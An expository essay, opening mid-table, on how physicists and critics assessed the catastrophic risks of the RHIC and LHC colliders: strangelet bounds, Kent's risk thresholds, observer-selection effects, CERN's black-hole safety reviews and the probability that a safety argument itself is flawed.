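| Moon, iron on iron at AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 | 2,000 |
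| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 | 2 million |
| Moon, gold on iron at AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 | 200 million |
| Moon, iron on iron at RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | 1 billion |

The step from five people to 6 billion is the weakest part of the argument. Kent treats the British rule as a limit on expected deaths, but a regulator could equally mean it to limit the risk to each person near the site. On that reading, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of destroying the Earth would comply, because nobody's own risk would exceed one in a million. Hardly anyone would accept that result, but it suggests that a rule for waste sites is of little use in judging risks to the planet until someone decides how it should scale with the number of people exposed.

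Other critics told Kent that he had counted the experiment's possible harms and left out its benefits. He thought this partly fair. The objection doesn't weaken the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people who would refuse to let an experiment kill 120 bystanders have already taken its benefits into account. It is stronger against the figure of 10⁻¹⁵, because at such low probabilities even a remote chance that RHIC would lead to a life-saving discovery might outweigh the danger. An equally remote chance of some other harm would count the other way, though. And since benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking, they can't support the physicists' public claim that there was no risk worth mentioning.

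### Future lives and asteroids

The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year leaves out everyone who would have been born later. To include them, Kent supposed that humanity had a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth remains habitable, about 10⁹ years, with a steady population of 10¹⁰ and lifespans of 10² years. That comes to 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives, or 10⁷ times the number alive at once. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by 10⁷ gives a limit of 10⁻²² a year.

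Kent called this calculation crude and conceded that it was controversial. People who are never born do not obviously lose anything, so it is hard to say who is harmed. He suggested that readers test their own view by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who answer no will find the extra factor of 10⁷ unconvincing. The British board agreed with Kent on one point, since its guidelines required at least equal protection for people living at any time in the future.

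Kent called it defeatist to object that hardly anything could meet a limit of 10⁻²² and that science would have to stop. He argued that more theoretical work on RHIC, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a great deal, and that people could revise the standard if it proved impossible to apply consistently. He did not estimate how far the bounds would have fallen. The CERN group's figure would have had to fall by thirteen orders of magnitude to meet the limit.

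Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the collider's risk with that of asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. If we allow for some chance of survival, the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. The "asteroid test", which Kent says was discussed in a Brookhaven memo of February 2000, among other places, would accept any artificial risk smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year. That threshold amounts to about six expected deaths a year. The CERN bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it narrowly fails even this test.

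Kent saw no reason why the existence of one risk should justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumbered its victims. Asteroid impacts are also not inevitable, since engineers can work on ways to deflect asteroids. Kent admitted that many thoughtful people considered the comparison with natural risks a reasonable test, and he did not claim to have refuted it. But he argued that the test was far from generally accepted, so a laboratory could not use it as if everyone agreed on it.

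### Who should judge

Kent wanted thresholds agreed beforehand, experts with no stake in the result, and researchers to find out well in advance whether an experiment could meet the standard. Without agreed thresholds, he wrote, the acceptable risk would depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory chose. The public could reasonably take their report for public relations.

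Few experts in high-energy physics were disinterested. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a later legal critique, notes that a delay at RHIC could well have had consequences for CERN, so the second group of physicists also had a stake. Kent himself thanked CERN for financial support.

He had another remedy, which does not require anyone to be free of ties. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he described splitting the work between one team that argues for safety and another that tries to refute it, and he took the second role himself. He thought ordinary scientific habits do not suit the problem. Physicists rightly ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being true, because otherwise they would get nothing done, but a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake. Nobody can claim a bound of one in fifty million without being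 at least that sure of the assumptions behind it, a problem that later writers put into a formula.

Kent found several assumptions that did not meet this standard. Dar and colleagues had called their limit "fool-proof", but it required strangelets to survive for long periods in space while absorbing hydrogen. Hydrogen might instead turn them into something harmless, even though heavier nuclei on Earth would make them grow. Or each absorbed nucleus might add to their speed until they were moving fast enough to break apart. Kent also identified a risk from the positively charged strangelets that both groups had dismissed. These cannot approach nuclei on Earth, but the pressure inside the Sun would push nuclei into them, and laboratories sometimes reuse detector parts in spacecraft, which could carry them there. He thought this risk was fairly small. It is extremely small, but contaminated equipment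 would still need careful handling.

These scenarios are strained, but they show that the supernova bound relied on physical assumptions that had not been justified with nearly the confidence required, and a single critic found those assumptions within a year.

Calogero recommended the same division of labour, with a "blue team" trying to assess the experiment objectively and a "red team" doing its best to prove it dangerous. He considered all the existing studies blue-team work. He also wanted more money spent on the question, and said he would be "puzzled and disturbed" if the assessment had received less than a few per cent of what the experiments cost. For a machine costing many hundreds of millions of dollars, a few per cent is $10 million or more, whereas the Brookhaven report was the work of four professors over a few months.

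He gave a good reason for spending it early. The strangelet risk depends on two probabilities. The first is the chance that dangerous strangelets can exist. This reflects only our ignorance, because they either can or cannot exist, and enough research would bring the number to 0 or 1. The second is the chance that RHIC would make one if they can exist. Quantum mechanics governs that chance, so it is never exactly zero, however much physicists learn. Research showing that dangerous strangelets cannot exist would therefore eliminate the danger for RHIC and every later collider.

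Calogero's sharpest remarks were about his colleagues. He had discussed the matter privately with many physicists, some of them friends, and most seemed to him more worried about how their words would affect the public than about stating the facts with complete objectivity. He called this a subjective assessment, and he named nobody and gave no examples, so readers cannot check it. He was not seriously worried about RHIC himself, because the experts unanimously saw no danger. This was a little awkward, since those experts were largely the people whose candour he doubted.

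### Putting a price on extinction

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, tried to do the cost-benefit calculation that Kent's critics had asked for, with both sides in dollars. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and supposed that RHIC had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing it each year. This gives an expected cost of $60 million a year, which the collider's benefits would have to cover on top of its ordinary expenses.

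This method is attractive because in principle it leaves nothing out, but Posner had to assume the probability. The expected cost drops to $1.2 million a year at the CERN group's bound, a negligible sum for a large laboratory. It is $600 million at the weakest of the revised lunar bounds and 60 cents at Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Apart from Kent's limit, these probabilities fit the same evidence only as upper bounds, and none of them is an estimate of the risk.

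The dollar value placed on extinction is just as uncertain. A total of $600 trillion comes to $100,000 for each of 6 billion people, before counting future generations, while American regulators were valuing a life at several million dollars. At $5 million a life, Posner's assumed probability would imply an expected loss of $3 billion a year, and RHIC would have to close. No one can say what a better understanding of quarks is worth, either. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by adjusting any of these numbers within a defensible range, which is a strong argument for Kent's idea of setting the standard first.

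### Survivors always observe survival

One bound in the revised report met all of Kent's standards. Using Hut's count of natural collisions, Busza and colleagues put the chance that RHIC's gold collisions would set off vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻²⁶. But that figure relies on our own survival as evidence. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained that such evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody can observe that their own species has been wiped out. Suppose vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be dead, but any remaining observers would look back on a long history without a disaster, just as we do.

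They repaired the argument in two ways. For black holes and strangelets, they looked at objects whose destruction we would have survived to observe. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see intact planets around other stars and intact stars more than 10 billion years old. This argument works unless the destruction of another planet would also have destroyed us, for example by throwing out particles that reached the Earth.

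The argument about vacuum decay needed a different correction, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and so can't be seen before it arrives. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space are destroyed at random, after an average time τ, then a region has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of lasting until time t. When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, since few regions last long enough to produce late ones. Using a model of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated how unlikely a date as late as the Earth's would be for each value of τ. If τ were under 1.1 billion years, an observer's planet would have less than one chance in a thousand of forming so late. That gives a natural catastrophe rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ a year, with 99.9% confidence.

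To apply their result for natural events to colliders, they used the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural events would trigger such a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. This put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

They had thanked Kent for spotting loopholes in a first version, but within weeks he replied that the repair contained a fundamental error. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he observed that an asteroid or a strangelet can only destroy a planet that already exists. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. The formula would hold only for a catastrophe that destroys a region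 as thoroughly before its planets form as afterwards.

Kent is right about most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, but not about vacuum decay, the only one for which they needed a planet's formation date. A vacuum bubble would destroy the gas from which a planet was going to form. The repaired bound for vacuum decay is also much stronger than 10⁻¹² a year, because natural gold collisions outnumber RHIC's by far more than 1,000 to one.

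For strangelets, Kent noted that the ratio of 1,000 falls to 10 on the most conservative assumptions in the Brookhaven report. He also objected to the word "reassuringly". A risk of 10⁻¹² a year comes to 0.006 expected deaths, which would pass his test of fewer than one expected death but is a thousand times the limit he derived from radiation policy.

Tegmark and Bostrom limited their result to disasters that nature could also cause. They excluded those that become possible only with new technology, such as extinction through engineered microorganisms.

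## 2001 to 2008: CERN's reviews of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Black holes had looked like the easiest danger to dismiss. In 1999 the Brookhaven panel, assuming that space has three dimensions, calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was far too weak to create one. According to Johnson, the panel called a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Even Calogero, who worried about strangelets, made the same assumption and thought that simple and therefore reliable calculations ruled black holes out.

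In 2001 two pairs of theorists dropped this assumption and considered what the LHC would do if space had extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. The pairs were Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Scott Thomas, and Savas Dimopoulos of Stanford and Greg Landsberg of Brown. Gravity between two objects normally becomes four times stronger when the distance halves. With two extra dimensions, it would become sixteen times stronger at each halving once the objects were closer than the size of those dimensions. Quarks inside colliding protons might then get close enough to collapse into a black hole, and Giddings suggested that the LHC might make one every second.

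The 1999 calculation still held if space had only three dimensions, and nobody had evidence of more. But CERN could no longer simply tell the public that colliders were too weak to make black holes.

### Relying on evaporation

By June 2002 CERN's director-general had asked six physicists, the LHC Safety Study Group, to examine the collider's safety. The members were Blaizot, Iliopoulos, Madsen, Ross, Sonderegger and Specht. CERN called the group independent, although one member worked there. Madsen's earlier work on the charge of strangelets had strengthened the safety case for RHIC.

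In their 2003 report, as Johnson quotes it, they accepted that on the new theory black holes "will be produced", but they saw no "conceivable risk" because they expected the black holes to vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that a black hole should give off particles and lose mass. Small black holes are hotter than large ones, so they radiate faster, and they get hotter still as they shrink. *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) puts the natural timescale of decay at about 10⁻²⁷ seconds for a black hole of the kind the LHC might make.

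Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and the original derivation uses waves of such high frequency that the known laws of physics may not apply to them. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer wrote that physicists should take seriously the possibility of small black holes that do not radiate. Few did, but the next year William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold concluded that "whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation remains an open question". Unruh's earlier work had helped persuade physicists that the effect was real.

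Unruh did not think the LHC was dangerous. He told the *New York Times* that critics who cited him had missed his point, and that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. In a 2007 talk he called the derivation shaky but the effect "almost certainly right". The physics had not changed much, but the 2003 group had rested its case about black holes on this effect alone. Nobody had observed it, and one of the leading experts on it was now saying that it was not quite certain.

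A second reason to expect the black holes to decay doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. If quarks can combine to make a black hole, quantum mechanics allows the black hole to turn back into ordinary particles, unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole from the LHC would carry no conserved quantity that ordinary particles lack. Giddings and Mangano thought both arguments very strong, but they still examined whether the Earth would be safe if both were wrong.

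### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

Giddings said he took up the question because his 2001 paper had prompted so many enquiries, and Michelangelo Mangano, a theorist at CERN, volunteered to join him. They spent nine months on it.

CERN's reviewers needed more than the Earth's survival of billions of years of cosmic rays to show that black holes from the LHC would be safe. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's safety report, estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. But as with strangelets on the Moon, the comparison is undermined by a difference in speed, because anything a cosmic ray creates here moves at nearly the speed of light. Most black holes from the LHC's head-on collisions would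 also exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second, because the two quarks that collide rarely have equal momentum, but a few might be slow enough to stay.

Whether the Earth could stop a fast black hole depends on the black hole's electric charge. Quarks are charged, so black holes that form from them usually would be too. A charged object loses energy steadily as it passes through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with a mass of up to about 7 TeV and that the Sun would stop much heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes seem to be harmless even if they never decay.

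A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. They roughly estimated that it would have to travel through about 3 million kilometres of rock, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, before slowing down much. The Sun could not stop it either. The supernova argument that physicists at CERN had used for strangelets also fails for neutral black holes, because those produced by collisions in deep space would fly out of the galaxy.

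A black hole that is both neutral and stable would be very strange. It would probably lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which an intense electric field creates pairs of particles. This mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, but it would have to occur without Hawking radiation for the black hole to be both neutral and stable. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They analysed the case anyway because existing knowledge of quantum black holes did not strictly exclude it.

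### How fast a black hole would grow

A new black hole at the LHC would be far smaller than a proton and would absorb matter slowly at first. To absorb a nucleus, it has to pull harder than the electric forces that hold the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeds the width of an atom, matter flows towards it more like a liquid.

The size of the extra dimensions determines how long this takes. While the black hole's reach is smaller than the extra dimensions, its gravity is unusually strong. Once its reach exceeds them, its gravity weakens to the ordinary strength and its growth slows. Larger extra dimensions therefore mean faster growth, and in the simplest models the extra dimensions are larger when there are fewer of them.

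Giddings and Mangano wanted to find the shortest time in which a black hole could endanger the Earth, so they assumed that it absorbs whole every nucleus it captures and that the Earth's interior flows without friction. For dense stars, they made the opposite assumptions to find the slowest growth. Their results depend on the total number of dimensions, which is four in the familiar world, counting time.

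| Total dimensions | Shortest time to threaten the Earth | Time to destroy a white dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most extreme case) | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years at most |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years at most |
| 7 | 6 billion to over 80 billion years | Up to 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | The heaviest black holes pass through |

Black holes in seven or more dimensions would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, because the Sun has only about five billion years left. In eight or more dimensions, a black hole that had been consuming the Earth for a hundred billion years would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes and release at most about 300 kilowatts.

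The times for five and six dimensions are long by human standards, but Giddings and Mangano considered them "too short to provide comfortable constraints". These are minimum times, and the true ones could be much longer, but a minimum of 30,000 years before the planet's destruction would hardly show that the collider was safe. For these cases, Giddings and Mangano needed a natural object that could capture a fast, neutral black hole and that would no longer exist if such black holes were dangerous.

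### Neutron stars and their magnetic fields

Neutron stars are dense enough to stop such a black hole within about a tenth of a millimetre, and a trapped black hole would then consume the star in at most about ten million years. Astronomers know of neutron stars more than a billion years old. If these stars were disappearing, people on Earth would still be alive to notice, so this argument avoids the problem Tegmark and Bostrom found in using our own survival as evidence.

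The difficulty is that cosmic rays lose energy on their way to the star. A neutron star has a magnetic field of at least 10⁸ gauss, roughly a hundred million times the Earth's, and a charged particle radiates energy as the field bends its path. A proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. One that crosses the field at right angles reaches the surface with at most 1.8 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts, however much it started with. Protons arriving near the magnetic poles keep more of their energy, but are about a thousand times rarer.

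Giddings and Mangano found two ways around this, but neither fully satisfied them. One relies on neutron stars that have a companion star. Cosmic rays could strike the companion and make neutral black holes, which would pass through the neutron star's magnetic field unaffected. This works if even a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons. It is less reliable if they are mostly heavy nuclei, because each nucleus's energy is split among many protons and neutrons. Physicists still disagreed about what the most energetic cosmic rays were made of.

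Neutrinos would also get through because they have no charge. On conservative assumptions, they should produce at least 5,000 black holes on a neutron star every million years. But nobody had yet detected neutrinos of the required energy, and Giddings and Mangano wrote that they would not take this lower bound "with absolute certainty".

### Eight white dwarfs

They settled on white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is much less dense than a neutron star, so it might not stop a black hole. But some white dwarfs have magnetic fields weak enough for cosmic rays to arrive with most of their energy.

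A white dwarf's ability to stop a black hole depends on how much matter lies in the black hole's path. A white dwarf with the Sun's mass has 13 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre along its diameter. That is twice the 6.5 × 10¹⁵ needed in six dimensions to stop the heaviest black hole that the LHC could conceivably make, at 14 TeV. The margin rises to a factor of twenty at 7 TeV, a more realistic upper limit because a good part of the collision energy would escape. In seven dimensions at 14 TeV, the star has to be at least 10% heavier than the Sun, and even then there is almost no margin. The Earth is safe in that case anyway, because the black hole grows so slowly.

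Even in the worst case, in which every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus, a white dwarf would catch more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. In the later stages, a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. A suitable white dwarf that has lasted 100 million years is therefore strong evidence that the Earth would last far longer than the Sun.

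A suitable star needs roughly the Sun's mass or more, a magnetic field no stronger than a few hundred thousand gauss, and an age of at least about 100 million years. Giddings and Mangano listed eight such stars, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

Johnson points out that the observations of five of these stars come from a single 2007 paper, so a flaw in that paper would leave only three of the eight. He adds that the astronomers did not know their measurements would later be used to judge the planet's safety, and might have taken more care if they had. Giddings and Mangano themselves mention that another method gave a lower mass for one of the eight.

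This weakness is less serious than it looks. The eight stars were only examples from a longer list of surveys, and on these figures one suitable star would be enough, since it should have captured thousands of black holes. An error in the calculation would be more serious, because it would affect all eight stars at once. Giddings and Mangano discuss one way this could happen. Matter falling into a black hole heats up and radiates, and if the radiation pushed back hard enough, the white dwarf might survive much longer than they calculated. They gave several reasons to doubt this, including that the same effect would be even more likely to slow growth inside the Earth, but they admitted that they could not rule it out for certain.

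The two parts of the argument also overlap. The Earth is safe if gravity returns to its ordinary strength at a distance below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). The evidence from white dwarfs rules out dangerous black holes if the return happens at any distance above about 15 ångströms. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of several without leaving a gap between the two ranges.

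### Who reviewed whom

In 2007, as construction neared its end and the press and public asked more questions, CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group to update the 2003 report. Four of its five members, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked in CERN's theory division. The group's report lists the fifth, Igor Tkachev, under the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, but Johnson notes that its first version had listed him at CERN too.

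For black holes, the group depended mainly on the paper by Giddings and Mangano, so Mangano was helping to assess his own work. Giddings and Mangano thank about 35 colleagues for guidance, including the group's other members, Ellis, Giudice, Tkachev and Wiedemann. Giddings was not on CERN's staff, but in 2006, before the project began, CERN had approved his application for a visiting post, which he took up in 2009. The US Department of Energy, which had its own agreement with CERN about the LHC, helped to fund his research.

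The group also dealt with strangelets, for which Dar and colleagues' earlier work had left the LHC with an awkward bound of about one in a thousand. Ellis and colleagues responded with evidence from RHIC rather than a better bound from astronomy. The particles from RHIC's collisions matched a simple model of a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, in which a strangelet would melt. The LHC would be at least as hot, and its collisions would have fewer surplus protons and neutrons per unit of volume to build a strangelet from. It should therefore make strangelets even more rarely than RHIC, if they can exist at all. They added that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of the furnace model, which would be among the first analyses of the data. Neither the Brookhaven panel nor the CERN physicists of 1999 had proposed such a check on the new machine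 itself.

The next reviewer was CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which has advised the CERN Council since 1954. Cavazza (2022), in *Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) meeting*, describes it as one of two subsidiary bodies of the Council, which governs the laboratory on behalf of its member states. According to the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, the Council's president asked for "an independent opinion" on the group's conclusions. A panel of five, Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner, examined the safety report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano, and the full committee endorsed the result.

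This was a better arrangement than Brookhaven's, where the laboratory's director chose the only official panel. The request came from the Council rather than the management, and none of the five had written either document. 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, had done important work on the quantum theory of black holes. But the panel still came from a standing committee of CERN, whose machine was under review. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee (2010) listed Braun-Munzinger, 't Hooft and Zwirner as members two years later. Cavalli-Sforza and Webber had recently written the *Briefing Book for the Zeuthen Workshop* with Mangano and eight others (Åkesson, Aleksan and colleagues, 2006), as part of the Council's work on a strategy for European particle physics. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and prove nothing about anyone's judgement, but they do mean that the panel was "independent" only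 of the authors and the management, not of CERN.

### Did the wording harden?

Johnson argues that the conclusion became stronger as it rose through CERN's hierarchy, until a risk that had been insignificant became inconceivable and then impossible. The documents used these words about black holes:

| Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | Not "a conceivable risk" |
| Giddings and Mangano, 2008 | "no risk of any significance whatsoever" |
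| Ellis and colleagues, 2008 | "no conceivable danger" |
| Scientific Policy Committee, 2008, as Johnson quotes it | "excluding any possibility" of danger |

The three documents of 2008 fit Johnson's account, but the 2003 report complicates it because it already used the word "conceivable". Ellis and colleagues said they were reiterating that report's conclusion, so they may have been repeating CERN's established language rather than strengthening Giddings and Mangano's wording. Johnson himself doesn't always distinguish between the phrases, and later in the same article he writes that Giddings and Mangano found no conceivable risk.

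The treatment of neutron stars is better evidence for his charge. Giddings and Mangano had explained at length why neutron stars did not quite settle the matter. Ellis and colleagues cited them, along with white dwarfs, as proof that cosmic rays make no dangerous black holes, and did not mention the magnetic fields, the uncertain make-up of cosmic rays or the undetected neutrinos. They also told readers that nature had already run the LHC's programme a hundred thousand times on the Earth, "and the planet still exists". This is no evidence about neutral black holes, as their own main source had shown. They did explain the problem of speed elsewhere in the report, but a reader who remembered only the hundred-thousand figure would remember the wrong argument.

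The Scientific Policy Committee made the strongest claims. In the passages that Johnson quotes, its members called the safety group's work a "proof" and described the astronomical data as "irrefutable", where Giddings and Mangano had written "solid". The committee's wording is hard to defend, because Giddings and Mangano had conceded that they could not be certain how radiation would affect a white dwarf. Johnson is mistaken, though, when he says the committee was wrong to mention the Sun because Giddings and Mangano never used it to exclude a risk. They used it to do so for charged black holes.

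None of the four conclusions includes a probability. "No risk of any significance" depends on what the writer considers significant, and Johnson reasonably calls it a value judgement. Because CERN's reviewers gave no figure, they avoided the Brookhaven panel's mistake of calling a weak bound comfortable, but they left critics like Kent with nothing to compare with a threshold.

### Did CERN abandon evaporation?

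Johnson also says that physicists offered each safety argument with complete conviction, first that colliders were too weak to make black holes and then that any black holes would evaporate, and quietly dropped each one when theory changed. He lists the 2003 evaporation argument as "abandoned" and says the 2008 group did not try to rely on it.

Ellis and colleagues state in their report's abstract that any microscopic black holes should decay by Hawking radiation before they reach the detector walls. In the body, they cite a broad consensus that Hawking radiation occurs, but acknowledge that no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect it directly. They add a separate argument that anything quarks can make can decay back into quarks. They also kept the 1999 argument that, under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC has no chance of making a black hole.

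Johnson is right that the safety case no longer depended on evaporation alone. In a single sentence, the Scientific Policy Committee's members described the change both as replacing "highly plausible theoretical concepts" with observations and as adding further layers of safety to the existing ones. The second description fits the report better. The LHC could destroy the Earth only if space had extra dimensions of a suitable size, black holes were stable against all expectation yet still lost their charge, and the calculations about white dwarfs were wrong.

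Still, Johnson's chronology gives some reason for doubt. Within nine years physicists had offered three different main reasons for the same conclusion, and the second and third each followed a theoretical paper that had weakened the one before. A sceptic could reasonably expect a fourth. But this is less likely because, unlike in the earlier arguments, Giddings and Mangano started by assuming that Hawking's theory was wrong. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on his theory, though it still requires assumptions about how gravity works at short distances.

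### The case for using insiders

CERN never presented the 2008 group as independent, and the main justification for relying on its own people was their competence. Johnson, citing a talk that Ellis gave at CERN, reports that particle physicists more or less say that only particle physicists are trained to follow the subject. A rule against any connection with the laboratory would also have excluded much of the relevant expertise. CERN boasted that half of the world's particle physicists came there to do their research, and nearly 9,000 were officially involved in its experiments.

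There was also a practical advantage, because Giddings knew the theory of black holes in extra dimensions as well as anyone, and Mangano knew what the LHC's collisions would produce. Together they found a flaw in the simple cosmic-ray argument, which CERN could have gone on using in public. They published their finding in *Physical Review D*, a journal outside CERN's control.

Johnson compares CERN to a drug company that takes a product to market on the assurance of five employees, who rely on a study that one of them wrote with a scientist about to take up a visiting post at the company. He thinks this would be "a scandal of epic proportions". The career stakes were high. CERN had given up nearly everything else to build the LHC, and particle physicists still remembered 1993, when the US Congress cancelled an even larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it.

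The argument from competence is a good reason to have CERN's physicists do the calculations, but a much weaker one for having them, and the colleagues who had helped them, write the official verdict. The decisive step in the safety argument concerned white dwarfs, and astronomers who study them do not need the LHC for their careers. Giddings and Mangano consulted several such specialists. CERN could have asked a few of them to try to refute the argument, as Kent and Calogero had recommended after RHIC, but nobody had that job in 2008.

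CERN also controlled when outsiders could start reviewing its safety case. Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to the safety group before showing it to other scientists, and both the paper and the group's report went to the Scientific Policy Committee in May 2008. The public first saw them in June, and CERN planned to start the machine in September. Brookhaven, by contrast, had published its report about eight months before RHIC's first collisions. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a detailed criticism of Giddings and Mangano's paper on 10 August, a month before the LHC's planned start.

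## 2008 to 2026: outside critics, the courts and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

CERN's reviewers had given the public arguments but no probability. In the same year, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper by three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why even a very small probability would not have settled the matter. Its example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. It leaves out argument failure, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind the argument is wrong.

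If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the rules of probability give

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the number in the report, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe even if it is. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The first term adds about one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

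Correcting for the chance that a safety argument is wrong matters when the reported risk is far below the rate at which experts make mistakes. It hardly changes ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. The extra uncertainty could also lower a reported risk that is already close to zero, but only slightly, because the figure has almost no room to fall.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked to medicine for measured error rates. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but one statistical model implied a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for 1 or 2% of the drugs they give, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues guessed from these figures that risk analysts make about one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

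Physicists may well be more careful than that, as the paper acknowledges, but the collider literature already contained errors. The Brookhaven panel's figure for the strength of gravity was wrong by a factor of tens of billions, and Kent had mistakenly doubled two of the bounds he was criticising.

A calculation can go wrong because of a simple unit error, which is how NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. (Ord and colleagues call it the Mars Climate Observer.) A model can leave out something important, like the lithium reaction that tripled the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from heat flow that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he could not have known that radioactivity was warming it from inside. The probability that an argument is sound, P(A), is the product of the probabilities that the theory is adequate,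 that the model is adequate given that theory, and that the calculation is correct.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The argument put the chance of disaster at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The risk from a flawed argument would exceed that bound unless the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were below about one in 1.5 million a year.

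A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, so that the evidence from white dwarfs is needed only if the arguments about evaporation and electric charge have both failed. But Calogero's warning about multiplying probabilities applies too, because two calculations from the same theory can easily fail together.

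### The sum for the LHC

To apply the formula to the LHC, Ord and colleagues set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must then stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They assumed that the chance of a serious error in CERN's safety report was only 10⁻⁴, which they considered generous to the report. To stay within the limit, the chance of disaster if the report is flawed must therefore be below 0.15%.

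They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as final, and that a group from several disciplines should estimate the missing numbers before the machine ran. They expected CERN to go ahead without those estimates, which it did.

The limit of 1,000 deaths matters a great deal. With the ten deaths that Kent guessed most people would tolerate, the 0.15% becomes 0.0015%.

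Even so, 0.15% is easier to reach than the paper suggests. If the white-dwarf calculation is wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions that let the LHC make black holes, and the black holes would have to be stable and yet lose their charge. Assigning each of these three conditions a 10% chance, given the ones before it, gives 0.1%, and most physicists would consider stability far less likely. This reasoning works only if the 10⁻⁴ refers to the white-dwarf calculation alone, because anyone who has already used the other arguments to make the whole report look reliable cannot use them again here.

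### Does the method forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues answered the objection that the method might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do it, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to bring disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for everyday actions but not for the LHC, because physicists had published papers explaining how the collider might make black holes.

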